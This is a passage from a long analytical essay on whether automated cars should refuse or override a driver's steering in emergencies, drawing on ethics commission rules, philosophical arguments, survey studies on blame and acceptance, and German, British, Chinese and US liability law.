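The commission also rejects any duty to sacrifice one's life for others, even if nothing else would save them. It holds that protecting oneself does not automatically rank below protecting innocent people. In its example, a highly automated car on a hillside road detects several children playing ahead. Someone driving manually could choose to drive over a cliff or steer towards the children and risk killing them. The commission objects to leaving this choice to a programmer because people would then no longer decide matters of life and death for themselves.

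This is consistent with rule 9, despite the apparent conflict, if sacrificing people means endangering those who would otherwise be safe. The car on the hillside is already heading for the children, and a system that steered it over the cliff would move the danger onto the driver. In the version of the motorway case with a concrete block, the woman is safe unless the driver steers at her. A car that keeps braking in its lane leaves the danger with the driver, although it also takes away the driver's only escape. This reading of rule 9 therefore supports refusing the swerve towards the woman, but not forcing a driver over a cliff. Some people will think the difference between moving a danger and leaving it in place is too small to justify a death, particularly if there are many children.

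The criterion, read literally, would forbid almost every evasive action. Hard braking puts the people behind at risk, and a swerve onto an apparently empty hard shoulder could hit somebody hidden by a van. To be usable, the criterion needs a minimum level of added risk, such as a substantial rise in the chance of serious injury to a person the car has detected. In the invented figures for the crate, the swerve raises the woman's chance from 5 to 40 per cent, which would pass any reasonable minimum. Choosing the minimum is a moral decision, much like choosing how heavily to weigh her injury against the driver's.

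The same report's best argument for driver control is Rule 8, under which nobody can program a choice between one life and another in a way that is beyond ethical question, and technology cannot "replace or anticipate the decision of a responsible driver". This could mean that the car should follow the driver's steering whenever lives are at stake on both sides. However, a person who looked up from a film two seconds ago is hardly making the kind of judgement the rule describes. A car that always gives the driver control is also following a program, and its maker can foresee that some drivers will steer at people.

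The commission's discussion of cars that share control with a driver is closer to the motorway case. The commission says that in an emergency, the control needed to reach a safe state must "remain with the vehicle if there is no time left to hand over". This passage is about handovers, not drivers who grab the wheel unasked, but the commission's reason, the greatest possible safety for users and others, applies to both.

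Two further rules make the car less dependent on its driver. Rule 17 requires a design that makes abrupt emergency handovers virtually unnecessary, and rule 19 requires the car to reach a "safe condition" without human help in an emergency. A car that meets both rules doesn't need the driver as a backup for failures it can detect. The driver's override then matters mainly for failures the car can't detect, and whether the override does more good than harm is a factual question.

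### From safer machines to a ban on driving

The boldest use of the overall-harm criterion would take the wheel away for the whole trip. Sparrow and Howard (2017), in *When human beings are like drunk robots*, argue as follows:

1. People may have a right to risk their own lives, but their right to impose risks on others without consent is much weaker.
2. The public tolerates the risks of driving because it values transport and convenience, and resents risks that those goods do not require. The strong support for drink-driving laws is evidence of this.
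3. Once driverless cars endanger other people less than human drivers do, anyone who takes the wheel adds a risk that transport no longer requires.
4. Driving by hand will then be wrong, and the law should forbid it.

In "When Human Beings Are Like Drunk Robots", Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard write that once driverless cars are safer than human drivers, a human driver becomes "the moral equivalent of a drunk robot". Until then, they think it is unethical to sell driverless cars.

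Sparrow and Howard expect lawsuits to push legislators towards a ban. A pedestrian might sue a driver for negligence for taking the wheel of a car that could have driven itself. Victims might also sue makers for offering manual control at all. Insurers would charge less to people who gave up the option of driving. Sparrow and Howard think a sudden ban on all manual cars is politically unlikely, partly because owners were keeping cars for about a decade. They think it more plausible that lawmakers would require new cars to have no manual option, or forbid people from manually driving self-driving cars on public roads. The second law would leave the steering wheel in place but make an ordinary override illegal.

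"Safer than a human driver" can mean safer than the average driver, than most drivers, or than the best. Suppose nine drivers each cause one crash over some long distance and a tenth, reckless driver causes 11, for an average of two. A car that causes 1.5 crashes over that distance is safer than the average driver but more dangerous than nine of the ten. Sparrow and Howard note that consequentialists, who judge a policy by its overall results, would introduce such a car at once, while a Kantian concerned with each individual might wait until it was safer than most drivers, or even the best. They expect engineers to close this gap quickly, and they think governments should reason as utilitarians about public health in the meantime. The gap matters more for overrides, which involve a particular driver rather than an average one. If the car is more dangerous than the nine careful drivers, they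 have no reason to leave the driving to it just because it is safer than average.

Müller and Gogoll (2020), in *Should Manual Driving be (Eventually) Outlawed?*, also support a ban on manual driving, but only in regular traffic and once automated cars are significantly safer. They use a thought experiment about a hand grenade to show that the risk in traffic is not negligible and that people do not accept such risks without compensation. They propose a compromise for people who love driving. But they set aside whether people should always be able to trigger an emergency mode that gives them control, because they consider it irrelevant to the ban. A country could therefore ban manual driving in regular traffic and still let passengers take control in an emergency. It could also allow manual driving but let cars block a dangerous swerve.

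Supporters of a ban can point to earlier safety rules. A legal commentary in Justia Verdict (2016) notes that few cars had turn signals before the 1940s, yet nobody now thinks hand signals are reason enough to do without them. It adds that the case against regulation is strongest when people risk only their own lives, which drivers seldom do. However, *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving* (2016) reports that ethicists widely treat driving as a clear case of permissible risk. Most would sooner reject a theory that forbade driving than give up driving. That view may date from a time when people often could not make a journey at all without a human driver.

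A libertarian can reply that people impose unnecessary risks on each other all the time. A jogger who could have used a treadmill might knock over a stranger on the pavement. On this view, only significant risks violate rights, and a single careful drive may not be one. In 2024, the United States had about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, so a ten-mile drive carried roughly a one in eight million chance of a death, including the driver's own. But Americans drive more than three trillion miles a year, and at that rate the risks add up to about 39,000 deaths. The two sides disagree about whether to judge each drive separately or driving as a whole.

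The libertarian reply only weakly supports the driver in the motorway case. Swerving towards the woman puts a large risk on one person within two seconds, so the swerve is significant even when judged on its own.

The Ethics Commission opposes compulsory automation. It accepts that the law may have to permit safer systems, but holds that a general gain in safety cannot by itself justify forcing people to use them. It says autonomy includes the freedom to make objectively unreasonable decisions, such as driving more aggressively, and that "there is no ethical rule that always places safety before freedom". According to CleanTechnica's *The German Constitution May Protect A Right To Human Driving* (2020), Di Fabio repeated in an interview with Volkswagen that people should be able to decide whether to give up control of the car.

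Deciding before a trip whether to drive is different from taking the wheel back two seconds before a collision. The commission asks how far the law should prevent drivers from choosing to take back control, and whether they have a duty not to drive if that would make the roads safer. It leaves the balance between safety and freedom to democratic decision and fundamental rights, so its opposition to a ban does not imply that drivers have a right to override the car in every emergency.

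### Why average safety does not settle one emergency

The evidence that driverless cars can be safer than human drivers is strong for one kind of service, robotaxis. Waymo's researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles, driven up to January 2025, with estimated human crash rates in the same cities. The driverless cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes that caused serious or fatal injuries, and 92 per cent fewer that injured pedestrians. An earlier study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, covering 25.3 million miles, found 88 per cent fewer liability claims for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for bodily injury than would be expected with human drivers.

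Waymo took part in both studies, though insurance claims come from people with no interest in making its cars look good. The first comparison is also too small to measure deaths, because human drivers at the American average would have had fewer than one fatality over 56.7 million miles. Both studies cover driverless taxis, mainly on city streets, so they don't measure how well a Level 3 car drives on a motorway, or how well its owner would take over after half an hour of reading.

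Even perfect figures of this kind would not be enough to judge an override, because they average over all miles, and hardly any of those miles contain an emergency. Applying the overall-harm criterion requires comparing the harm if the car obeys with the harm if it refuses, in the emergencies where drivers actually try to take over. Those emergencies are not a random sample. Drivers grab the wheel when something looks wrong, and sometimes it looks wrong because the system has failed. A system with an excellent record per mile could therefore do badly in these cases. A driver's record can mislead too, since even a driver with a spotless one may be unable to respond usefully two seconds after looking up.

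The following invented figures for 1,000 emergency overrides show how much depends on the grouping.

| Condition of the car's sensors | Overrides | Injuries prevented by obeying | Injuries caused by obeying | Net effect of obeying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear view | 900 | 5 | 55 | 50 more injuries |
| Impaired by sun, rain or dirt | 100 | 35 | 5 | 30 fewer injuries |
| Total | 1,000 | 40 | 60 | 20 more injuries |

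Overrides as a whole do more harm than good, so applying the criterion to all of them together supports refusing every one, which avoids 20 injuries. But refusing only when the car's view is clear would avoid 50. The criterion should therefore apply separately to the narrowest groups of cases that the car can reliably tell apart. A car can often detect low sun, a dirty lens or conflicting camera and radar readings, and it could yield to the driver more readily in those conditions.

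As a reason for an altruistic waiver, the criterion also has to rest on injuries to other people, not to the drivers themselves.

The car will refuse control to some drivers who are right to want it, like the five in the first row. Supporters of refusal can compare these cases to airbag failures, as the Ethics Commission does for automated systems in general. The Commission holds that a death caused by a badly inflating airbag is a wrong, but that the maker is not liable if it did everything reasonable to minimise such risks. The comparison works only as long as the maker keeps looking for mistaken refusals, which requires recording crashes after refusals as well as after overrides.

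### Accepting more risk so that more people live

Suppose the driver can survive only if several other people die. The German commission refuses to let a car sacrifice one person to save several, because this would treat that person as a mere instrument. It also prohibits any distinction by personal features such as age, gender, or physical or mental constitution, which rules out systems like the version of Narayanan's reasoner that uses the age of the person ahead.

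Yet the same rule allows that "general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable". The commission reasons that nobody knows before a crash who the victims will be, so a program that lowers the risk to every road user equally was in everyone's interest, including that of the people it later harms. It compares this to compulsory vaccination, which injures a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand. The commission's members could not agree on emergencies in which several people are already in danger and the only question is how many to save.

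Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller had used a similar idea to argue for a mandatory ethics setting, under which the state would prescribe how every automated car chooses between lives. They argue that letting each user select a personal ethics setting instead would create a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does better by acting selfishly but everyone is worse off if all do so.

Pan (2022) gives the simplest version of their argument in a set of slides, *Autonomous cars*. Two people travel in one car and a third travels alone in another. Each person is equally likely to be in any seat, and a collision will kill everyone in one of the cars. If the cars minimise deaths, the person travelling alone dies, so each person's risk of death is one in three. If each car protects its own occupants, the pair and the lone traveller are equally likely to be the victims, so 1.5 people die on average and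 each person's risk is one in two.

The argument concerns one of the travellers, Johanna. For the mixed cases, we assume that chance decides which car's setting determines the outcome, and that Johanna's setting governs whichever car she is in. The table gives her risk of dying, with the expected number of deaths in brackets.

| Johanna's setting | Everyone else minimises deaths | Everyone else protects their own car |
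|---|---|---|
| Minimise deaths | 33% (1.00) | 67% (1.33) |
| Protect her own car | 17% (1.17) | 50% (1.50) |

Johanna lowers her risk by about 17 percentage points if she protects her own car, whatever the others do. If the others reason the same way, everyone ends up with a risk of 50 per cent, although all of them would prefer 33. Gogoll and Müller conclude that only state regulation can prevent this. They argue that the mandatory setting should follow the maxim "Minimize the harm for all people affected!" (quoted in Bracanović, *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*).

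If the argument is sound, it counts against overrides as well as personal settings. A driver who can take control can follow the mandatory setting until it would work against them, then override it. In practice, few drivers could do this deliberately, because a two-second emergency leaves too little time to think it through. A mandatory setting might therefore remain more effective in a car with an override than the theory suggests.

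The argument for a mandatory setting is weak because it assumes that everyone is equally likely to be in any seat. Under that setting, someone who always drives alone would die in every collision of this kind, compared with half of them if all cars were selfish, while someone who always travels with another person would never die. The mandate is in both people's interest only if they choose it without knowing which of them they are. For the same reason, it does not meet the commission's condition that the program must reduce everybody's risk equally. Pedestrians are a further problem for the argument because they have no car to set, so they cannot give up anything in return for other people's restraint.

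### A setting that users choose

Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, would leave the decision to the user. They imagine a control with three main settings. In altruistic mode the car puts other people first, in egoistic mode it puts its passengers first, and in impartial mode it treats everyone alike and minimises deaths. When no passenger is in danger, the car minimises deaths whatever the setting.

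Because real crashes involve probabilities, the proposal also includes a knob that turns continuously. The knob gives the passenger's life a weight of *x* and another person's a weight of 1 − *x*. The car then takes the path with the lower weighted risk, as in Goodall's formula. In the table, the passenger is at risk if the car swerves, and the other person is at risk if it continues.

| Weights (passenger / other) | Chance of death (passenger / other) | Result for swerving / continuing | Car's choice |
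|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 / 0.40 | 50% / 90% | 0.30 / 0.36 | Swerve |
| 0.60 / 0.40 | 50% / 70% | 0.30 / 0.28 | Continue |
| 0.50 / 0.50 | 50% / 70% | 0.25 / 0.35 | Swerve |
| 0.95 / 0.05 | 10% / 100% | 0.095 / 0.05 | Continue |
| 0.99 / 0.01 | 2% / 100% | 0.020 / 0.01 | Continue |

In the last row, the car kills somebody for certain to spare its passenger a 2 per cent risk. Contissa and colleagues doubt that the law could accept this, and leave each legal system to limit how selfish a setting may be. If the knob allowed an illegal setting, they would hold both the maker and the user liable.

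Their main argument for the knob is legal. The car's user is in danger and may be able to plead necessity, whereas a programmer is safe in an office and would be choosing between strangers' lives. The knob returns the choice to someone the law may excuse. The English cases on necessity suggest that this would not work everywhere. A user who sets the knob weeks earlier is also not acting under the pressure that makes such an excuse persuasive.

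They also worry that people may refuse to use cars with a compulsory impartial setting. Suppose that a certain amount of travel causes 100 deaths with human drivers and 20 with driverless cars, and that 1 per cent of those 20, or 0.2 deaths, occur in real dilemmas between lives. If the compulsory setting prevents a third of these, as in Johanna's case, it saves about 0.07 lives. Every 1 per cent of travel that returns to human drivers adds 0.8 deaths. On these invented figures, the setting would cause more deaths than it prevents if even one traveller in a thousand avoided driverless cars because of it.

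People who could choose their car's settings would still be tempted to put their own safety first. Contissa and colleagues expect insurers to charge more for selfish settings, and a high enough premium could lead Johanna to prefer minimising deaths. But rich users could then pay for priority over pedestrians, who would receive nothing for the extra risk.

The danger-shifting criterion also limits what a user may choose. A driver can give up their own protection, but cannot use a setting to waive the claim of the woman on the hard shoulder. With the earlier figures for the crate, the car would allow the swerve towards her only if its user had set *x* above about 0.81. A lawmaker who accepts rule 9 would remove the settings that allow this. The driver could still choose how much risk to accept for the sake of others. The knob has an advantage over a mandate here, because if the driver chose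 the altruistic setting, a car that later resists the wheel is acting on the driver's own decision.

Bracanović rejects personal settings because they let users treat strangers merely as a means to their own survival, and because they would increase deaths if most people chose selfishly. Bracanović also rejects mandatory settings, because they take moral decisions away from individuals and let the state use some people merely as a means to save others. Bracanović compares mandatory settings to John Harris's "survival lottery", in which a computer picks healthy people at random and doctors kill them for their organs, saving two or more patients each time. Even a utilitarian might reject the lottery because of the fear it would spread. Bracanović would instead build cars with no rule for choosing one human life over another.

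The comparison with the lottery is only partly fair. The lottery kills people who were in no danger, whereas many road dilemmas involve people who are all in danger already. A car without such a rule must still do something, and if it only brakes in its lane, somebody will usually be worse off than if it had swerved. The maker must also decide in advance whether the car will let a driver steer towards a person.

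*Autonomous Vehicles and Ethical Settings* argues for a compromise between mandatory and personal settings, with mandated defaults. These could improve safety because many people never change defaults, but the few who do might be the most selfish.

According to Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, the commission's report paved the way for Germany's 2021 act on autonomous driving. For driverless vehicles, the act gives human life the highest priority and forbids the system to weigh lives by personal characteristics, but it doesn't prescribe a choice between one life and several. Kirchmair and the philosopher Norbert Paulo have since argued that the public cannot avoid that choice. *Enter Technico*, Hölzer's (2025) review of their book, quotes their conclusion that "we the people have to decide who to save and who to kill".

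Of the three criteria, the greater number is the weakest reason to refuse control to a driver who has not agreed in advance. Applying it means moving danger onto the driver, which is what the danger-shifting criterion forbids a driver to do to others. The reason becomes stronger as the extra risk to the driver shrinks. Hitting a barrier slightly harder to avoid three people imposes far less on the driver than going over a cliff.

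### Claims that the law already enforces

Drivers already have to give way to strangers. On German motorways, as soon as traffic slows to walking pace, drivers must form an emergency corridor between the left-hand lane and the lane next to it. Anyone who doesn't faces a fine of at least 200 euros and a month's driving ban. In California, drivers must pull over to the right and stop for an emergency vehicle with its siren and red light on. The police there can also close an area during a disaster.

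California has extended this power to driverless fleets. Under AB 1777, a 2024 law whose requirements apply from July 2026, emergency officials can electronically order a maker to keep its cars out of an area. The maker then has two minutes to direct them to leave or avoid it. The cars must have a voice link that lets emergency crews at the scene talk to a remote human operator. NHTSA, the federal regulator, also issued a demand concerning first responders in July 2026.

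These duties show that a collective claim can override a driver's wishes without the driver's consent. But they are poor evidence for the greater-number criterion, because they normally delay the driver rather than expose the driver to a serious risk of injury. The law also enforces them by punishing drivers after they disobey, not by preventing them from steering.

In cars with a driver, there are good reasons to keep letting the driver enter an area that officials have ordered cars to avoid. Such an order usually leaves minutes to respond, so the car can warn the driver instead of refusing, as it would have to in a two-second emergency. The driver may also have a reason to enter that the official did not foresee. Someone fleeing a wildfire may have only one road left, and if it runs through the closed area, a car that refused to enter could kill its occupants.

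Sometimes letting the driver take over is safer for other people. In 2023, San Francisco's fire department recorded dozens of incidents in which driverless cars obstructed its crews. If a car with a steering wheel stops in front of an ambulance, the quickest way to clear the road may be for the person inside to drive. A system that resisted the wheel because it had classified the manoeuvre as unusual would delay the ambulance.

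An official who can keep whole fleets of cars away from a fire could use the same channel to keep them away from a lawful demonstration. The Ethics Commission considers complete central control of traffic ethically questionable if it cannot safely rule out total surveillance of road users and manipulation of their vehicles. An identifiable official should therefore issue each fleet order, with a stated reason and a fixed expiry time, so that a court can check it afterwards.

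## What people accept, and who is held responsible

A feature that lets a car refuse its driver's commands can protect people only if makers include it and drivers buy cars that have it. Drivers' willingness to buy depends largely on whether they trust the car's judgment. Makers' willingness to include the feature depends a lot on who is blamed when the car makes a mistake.

### Drivers who had just been overruled

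In *Designing a Guardian Angel*, Maurer, Erbach and colleagues (2018) let a car overrule 24 drivers in a simulator at Bosch, the German car-parts company, and then asked the drivers what they thought of it. The participants were driving by hand, so the system was more like emergency braking that can also steer than a Level 3 car.

Each person drove two routes. On one, a police car crossed at high speed just as the driver pulled away from a stop line, and the driver's car braked and steered slightly left to avoid it. On the other, the experimenters asked the driver to photograph the scenery and text a friend, so all 24 drivers missed the sign for the last turning. At the last possible moment, the car braked hard and made the turn for them. On each route, half the drivers heard beeps and half heard a spoken explanation as the car intervened.

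After the near-collision, 23 of the 24 participants wanted the safety function in their own car. The other participant thought the situation had been under control. Participants had mixed opinions on the forced turn, and one feared losing driving skills by relying on it.

The videos show that pedal use is a poor guide to what a driver wants. Most drivers kept pressing the accelerator while the car was avoiding the police car, although nearly all later said they wanted the function. When the car made the missed turn, people counter-steered, braked or accelerated against it.

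A written questionnaire then asked about trust more generally. Only eight participants preferred to hand over control in critical situations. Ten said it depended on the situation, and six wanted to drive without automation.

The gap between 23 and eight is partly due to the different questions. One was about a device that had just prevented a crash, while the other was an open question about trusting technology, and the researchers sorted the answers afterwards. The ten undecided people had not refused, and if all of them would accept an override in the right circumstances, the total would rise from eight to 18.

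The rest of the gap probably reflects the fact that the car's decisions in the simulator's safety test were always correct. One participant wrote that the car should stand above the driver's orders, "Provided that these decisions are correct". Fourteen participants said they would stop using a system that had behaved erratically, and only two said they would carry on. Support for a flawless override is therefore weak evidence that people would support a real one, which will sometimes block a driver who is right.

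Maurer and colleagues also found that nine participants called the car's system autonomous and 15 did not. The researchers concluded that people did not clearly understand their own responsibilities.

The sample was small and came from Bosch itself and a nearby university. Twenty participants were under 40, and 23 rated their affinity for technology as high or very high. Even if the sample had been random, support from 23 out of 24 participants would be compatible with support from anywhere between 79 and nearly 100 per cent of the population, and support from eight out of 24 with 16 to 55 per cent.

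A more serious limit for the motorway case is that avoiding the police car protected the driver as well as the police, so nobody in the simulator experienced a car that put its driver in more danger to protect someone else.

### Approving of a sacrifice and buying it

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) reports six online surveys with 1,928 participants in the United States. In the first, 76 per cent of 182 people thought it more moral for a driverless car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. But when the sacrifice would save only one pedestrian, 23 per cent approved.

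In another survey, 259 people rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to buy a self-driving car, while imagining themselves in it with a family member or someone else they knew. The median was 50 for a car that protected its passengers and 19 for one that would sacrifice the respondent and a relative to save more people. Most participants still judged the second kind of car more moral and wanted other people to own it.

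A law requiring the sacrifice did not solve the problem, because people said they would be less likely to buy a car under such a law. Among 393 people in the last survey, the median likelihood of buying was 59 without the law and 21 with it. This gives some support to the worry that a mandatory setting could lead to more deaths by keeping people in cars they drive themselves. But respondents were stating intentions about a product that nobody sold, and most had never sat in a driverless car. A question that describes a relative's death will also lower anyone's interest in buying.

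Later studies suggest that people's answers depend heavily on how researchers ask the question. *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), by several of the same researchers, collected about 40 million choices between victims from people around the world. It found a strong preference for saving more lives but only a weak one for sparing pedestrians over passengers. Bigman and Gray (2020) objected that the game forced people to favour somebody. When they added an option to treat people equally, most participants chose it over favouring people by features such as age or sex.

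Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-of-ignorance reasoning favors the greater good*, found that participants were more likely to approve of a car that saved the greater number if they had first been asked to imagine having an equal chance of being any of the people involved. But in *Blame It on the Self-Driving Car* (2020), Gill found that participants thought it more permissible to harm a pedestrian to protect themselves when an automated car made the decision than when they were driving a regular car, because they attributed responsibility to the machine. The effect weakened when the victim was a child or there were five pedestrians.

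Gill's result suggests a problem with a personal ethics setting. People who would hesitate to steer at a stranger themselves may be more willing to let their car do it.

None of these surveys asked about a car that blocks its driver's attempt to swerve. In the concrete-block version of the motorway case, the car would leave its driver in a danger that already exists, whereas the cars in the 2016 surveys put their passengers in a new one. The answers might differ a good deal, particularly if the car blocks the driver's steering for two seconds and otherwise follows it. The finding that 23 per cent approved of sacrificing one passenger for one pedestrian is therefore weak evidence of how many buyers would accept a Level 3 car that can suppress a dangerous input.

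### Blame when a human and a machine share control

In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) compared a car that can override its human driver, which can be called a *guardian car*, with one that drives itself but lets the human override it, which can be called a *supervised car*.

Participants read short stories in which such a car kills a pedestrian. In a *bad intervention*, whoever is driving stays safely in the lane, but the other party swerves into a pedestrian in the next lane. In a *missed intervention*, whoever is driving heads for a pedestrian and the other party does nothing. Participants rated, on 100-point scales, how much each party was to blame and how much each had caused the death. The two ratings did not differ significantly, so the researchers combined them.

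They recruited Americans through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The first study had 786 participants, the second had 779 and the third had 973. The table gives the average ratings from the first two studies.

| Story | Design | Human (study 1 / study 2) | Car or company (study 1 / study 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad intervention | Guardian car: the car swerves | 19 / 24 | 84 / 78 |
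| Bad intervention | Supervised car: the human swerves | 87 / 83 | 16 / 22 |
| Missed intervention | Guardian car: neither reacts | 78 / 73 | 53 / 49 |
| Missed intervention | Supervised car: neither reacts | 73 / 70 | 57 / 60 |

When only one party made a mistake, that party got most of the blame, with no significant difference between the human and the machine. When both made mistakes, the human got more blame than the machine in both designs. It didn't matter much who had been driving and who had the last chance to act.

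People seem to blame a machine less when a human shares control of the car. In the first study, a second machine replaced the human in one version of the car, and each machine received about 68 points of blame after a missed intervention. In the second study, a fully automated car received 76. Participants had rated humans and machines as equally competent, so low expectations of the machine do not explain the difference. Awad and colleagues leave its cause open.

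People with no control also got some blame. The passenger of a fully automated car that killed someone received about 30 points in both kinds of story. An owner who gives up all control to keep other people safe may still face public anger when the car makes a mistake.

The pattern did not hold in the third study, where the choice was between killing one pedestrian and killing five. Participants blamed the human and the machine about equally for a missed intervention, and the ratings were much lower overall, at 40 or less. This is a reason not to apply the other results to the concrete block case, where people disagree about the right action. They apply better to a clear mistake, such as swerving toward a woman to avoid a cardboard box.

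### The choice facing a maker

A maker that only wanted to avoid blame would usually choose the supervised car. Let *b* be the share of fatal crashes that are bad interventions, with the rest being missed ones, and suppose it is the same in both designs. On the first study's averages, the blame per crash on the car or company is:

- guardian car: 83.9*b* + 53.5(1 − *b*)
- supervised car: 16.2*b* + 57.2(1 − *b*)

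The guardian car receives more blame once *b* exceeds about 5 per cent. With the second study's averages, the threshold is about 16 per cent.

This sum counts blame per crash, but a good guardian also prevents crashes. Suppose a supervised car has 100 fatal crashes in which neither party reacts. A guardian car that cut these to 60 but caused ten deaths by intervening wrongly would attract about 29 per cent less total blame and have 30 per cent fewer deaths. Adding up ratings is crude, since a single shocking case can damage a company more than a dozen ordinary ones, but the example shows that a maker need not face more blame for choosing the guardian. The maker does need to show that the guardian prevents far more deaths than it causes.

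A Level 3 car with suppression adds a step that the stories lack, because the car can refuse when the human tries to override its driving. If a maker leaves suppression out and the driver swerves into the woman, the crash resembles a bad intervention by the human, for which the car or company received 16 to 22 points. If the maker includes suppression and it blocks a swerve that the driver needed, the nearest match is a bad intervention by the machine, for which the figure was about 80. Since suppression is optional, makers who fear blame have a reason to omit it, even if it would protect people on the hard shoulder.

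Awad and colleagues expect juries to be too lenient with carmakers when both driver and car make mistakes, which would weaken the pressure to improve the cars. They suggest that central regulation may have to supply that pressure. They also warn that drivers could learn to leave a machine's mistake uncorrected, because they may share the blame if they step in. Short written stories cannot show how often drivers would think this way in an emergency.

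### The German duty to take over

Legislators can assign responsibility differently from the public. Section 1b of Germany's Road Traffic Act lets the driver look away but requires them to take over on request or in "obvious circumstances". This duty matters in court because whoever switches the system on is still legally the driver, even with no hand on the wheel.

In Germany, a crash victim can claim compensation from the vehicle's keeper, usually its owner, who is liable even if not at fault. The driver is also liable unless they can prove they were not at fault. A driver who was watching a film, as section 1b allows, and received no warning has a good chance of proving this, but one who ignored a transition demand for ten seconds does not. When Germany introduced these rules in 2017, it doubled the maximum compensation for crashes involving automated driving, to 10 million euros for deaths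 and injuries and 2 million for property damage.

The arrangement pays victims without first settling who controlled the car. The driver has a harder task, because he or she must show afterwards that the "obvious circumstances" were not obvious to someone looking at a screen. The court will already know about the crash, and a hazard that killed someone tends to look obvious in hindsight.

Good records reduce this problem. German law requires the car to store the time and place of every change of control between human and system, every demand to take over and every technical fault. This doesn't cover a pull on the wheel that the system suppresses, because control never changes hands. United Nations Regulation 157 requires a Level 3 car to log any reduction or suppression of the driver's input. Without that entry, a driver whose attempt to steer away was suppressed would appear to have done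 nothing.

### British immunity, and a duty to avert danger

Under the United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driving seat is a "user-in-charge" while an approved self-driving feature is on, and cannot be guilty of an offence arising from the way the car drives. An "authorised self-driving entity", normally the maker or software developer, is responsible for the driving and can face regulatory penalties. The user must still take over when the car issues a "transition demand", and loses the immunity once the time allowed runs out.

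Before recommending this scheme, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission asked in a 2018 consultation whether a user-in-charge should also be guilty of a crime if they know of a risk of serious injury and fail to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

The case for making it a crime not to intervene is intuitive. A man might look up from his film, see that the car has failed to detect a child in the road, have time to brake, and go back to the film. Unlike a passer-by who fails to rescue a stranger, he has brought the car onto the road and has the brake under his foot. It would be odd for the law to punish a driver who glances at a phone but not this man.

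But if users had a duty to take over when they saw danger, prosecutors would have to prove what the user had noticed. The duty would also reward people for never looking up, since only those who saw the danger could break it. And fear of prosecution, on top of fear of a crash, might encourage hasty takeovers like the one in Mountain View. The Act creates no such offence. This protects users from blame for accidents they had no real chance to prevent, but it also protects the rare person who sees one coming and does nothing.

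In the motorway case, immunity gives the driver a reason not to take over. As long as the system is driving, the driver is not criminally responsible for how it drives. A driver who takes the wheel and steers towards the woman takes on the ordinary duties of driving and may have to answer for the swerve in court. This discourages useful overrides as much as reckless ones. The effect is probably small, though, because few people will think about criminal law in two seconds.

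The woman's compensation does not depend on any of this. Under a 2018 Act, the insurer pays when an insured automated car causes a crash while driving itself, and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the maker. If the human was driving, ordinary compulsory insurance covers her.

### China's August 2026 draft

China's current trial rules mostly follow Shenzhen's regulations, according to iChongqing, a local news outlet. Under these rules, if a driver is present and the car is responsible for a crash, the driver pays first and may then recover the money from the maker or seller if a defect caused the crash. Drivers will often find it difficult to prove a software defect against a car company.

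A draft revision of China's Road Traffic Safety Law would require the maker or importer to deal with any traffic violation that a car commits while its automated driving function is active (Article 97 of *Draft Revision*, an unofficial English translation). *Guide to Provisions Relevant to Automated Driving*, a companion to the translation, explains that the maker is exempt only if it proves that the function had nothing to do with the violation. Ordinary rules apply if the function is off or the car has only driver assistance, according to China Daily's *China enhances legal framework for autonomous vehicles in draft road safety law* (2026).

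Reports disagree about which cars China's draft rule on automaker liability covers. Huang (2026), in *China shifts autonomous driving liability to automakers in draft traffic law*, reads the draft as making the automaker liable while Level 3 functions are active. AutoTechInsight's *China proposes requiring automakers to handle fully autonomous vehicle violations* refers to cars in "fully autonomous mode", which suggests a higher level. The draft's chapter on automated driving defines an automated vehicle, without reference to the SAE levels, as one that continuously performs all the driving tasks for the driver within its design conditions. A Level 3 car does that until it prompts the driver to take over, so Huang's reading fits the text better.

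Huang goes beyond the text in applying it to crashes. The chapter requires compulsory insurance, lets the police retrieve the car's data after a crash, and leaves the insurance details to the State Council, China's cabinet. It does not settle who ultimately pays for injuries. A maker could therefore be held responsible for a speeding violation while the driver's insurer pays for the injuries of the person the car hit.

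Overrides also leave responsibility unclear. Suppose a driver presses the accelerator and the car speeds while the system is still steering. Because the function is active, Article 97 seems to presume that the maker is responsible, and the maker would have to prove that the driver's foot caused the violation. This burden is sensible, since the maker designed the recorder and understands the data. It is harder to say whether such a violation has "nothing to do with" a system that was steering at the time, and the chapter does not address this.

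Two other articles of the draft would require makers to prevent the automated function from switching on outside its design conditions, to train owners, and to describe the system's limits truthfully. China's legislature took comments on the draft until 26 September 2026, according to MLex's *China seeks feedback on road-safety law revision covering autonomous vehicles* (2026).

### Benavides v. Tesla

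An American jury has divided responsibility for a crash in which the driver overrode part of the system. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving home to Key Largo, Florida, in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot switched on. Autopilot is a driver-assistance system, so McGee was legally the driver throughout. The facts below come from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), which records what the two sides agreed on and what they disputed.

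On that road, Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph (72 km/h). McGee pressed the accelerator no more than a fifth of the way down and reached 62 mph (100 km/h). The car kept steering itself. About a minute before the crash, it displayed a message that cruise control would not brake while he was overriding it. Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it.

The road ended in a T-junction. The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a parked Chevrolet Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it gave no audible alert and did not brake. Autopilot shut itself off with a visual alert 1.65 seconds before impact, when the car was about 46 metres away. The car hit the Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

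McGee had ample opportunity to prevent the crash. He admitted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet (305 metres) away, a distance he would cover in 11 seconds at his speed. He also said he knew that watching for stop signs was his job. Both sides agreed that in the last five seconds he was better placed than Tesla to avoid the crash.

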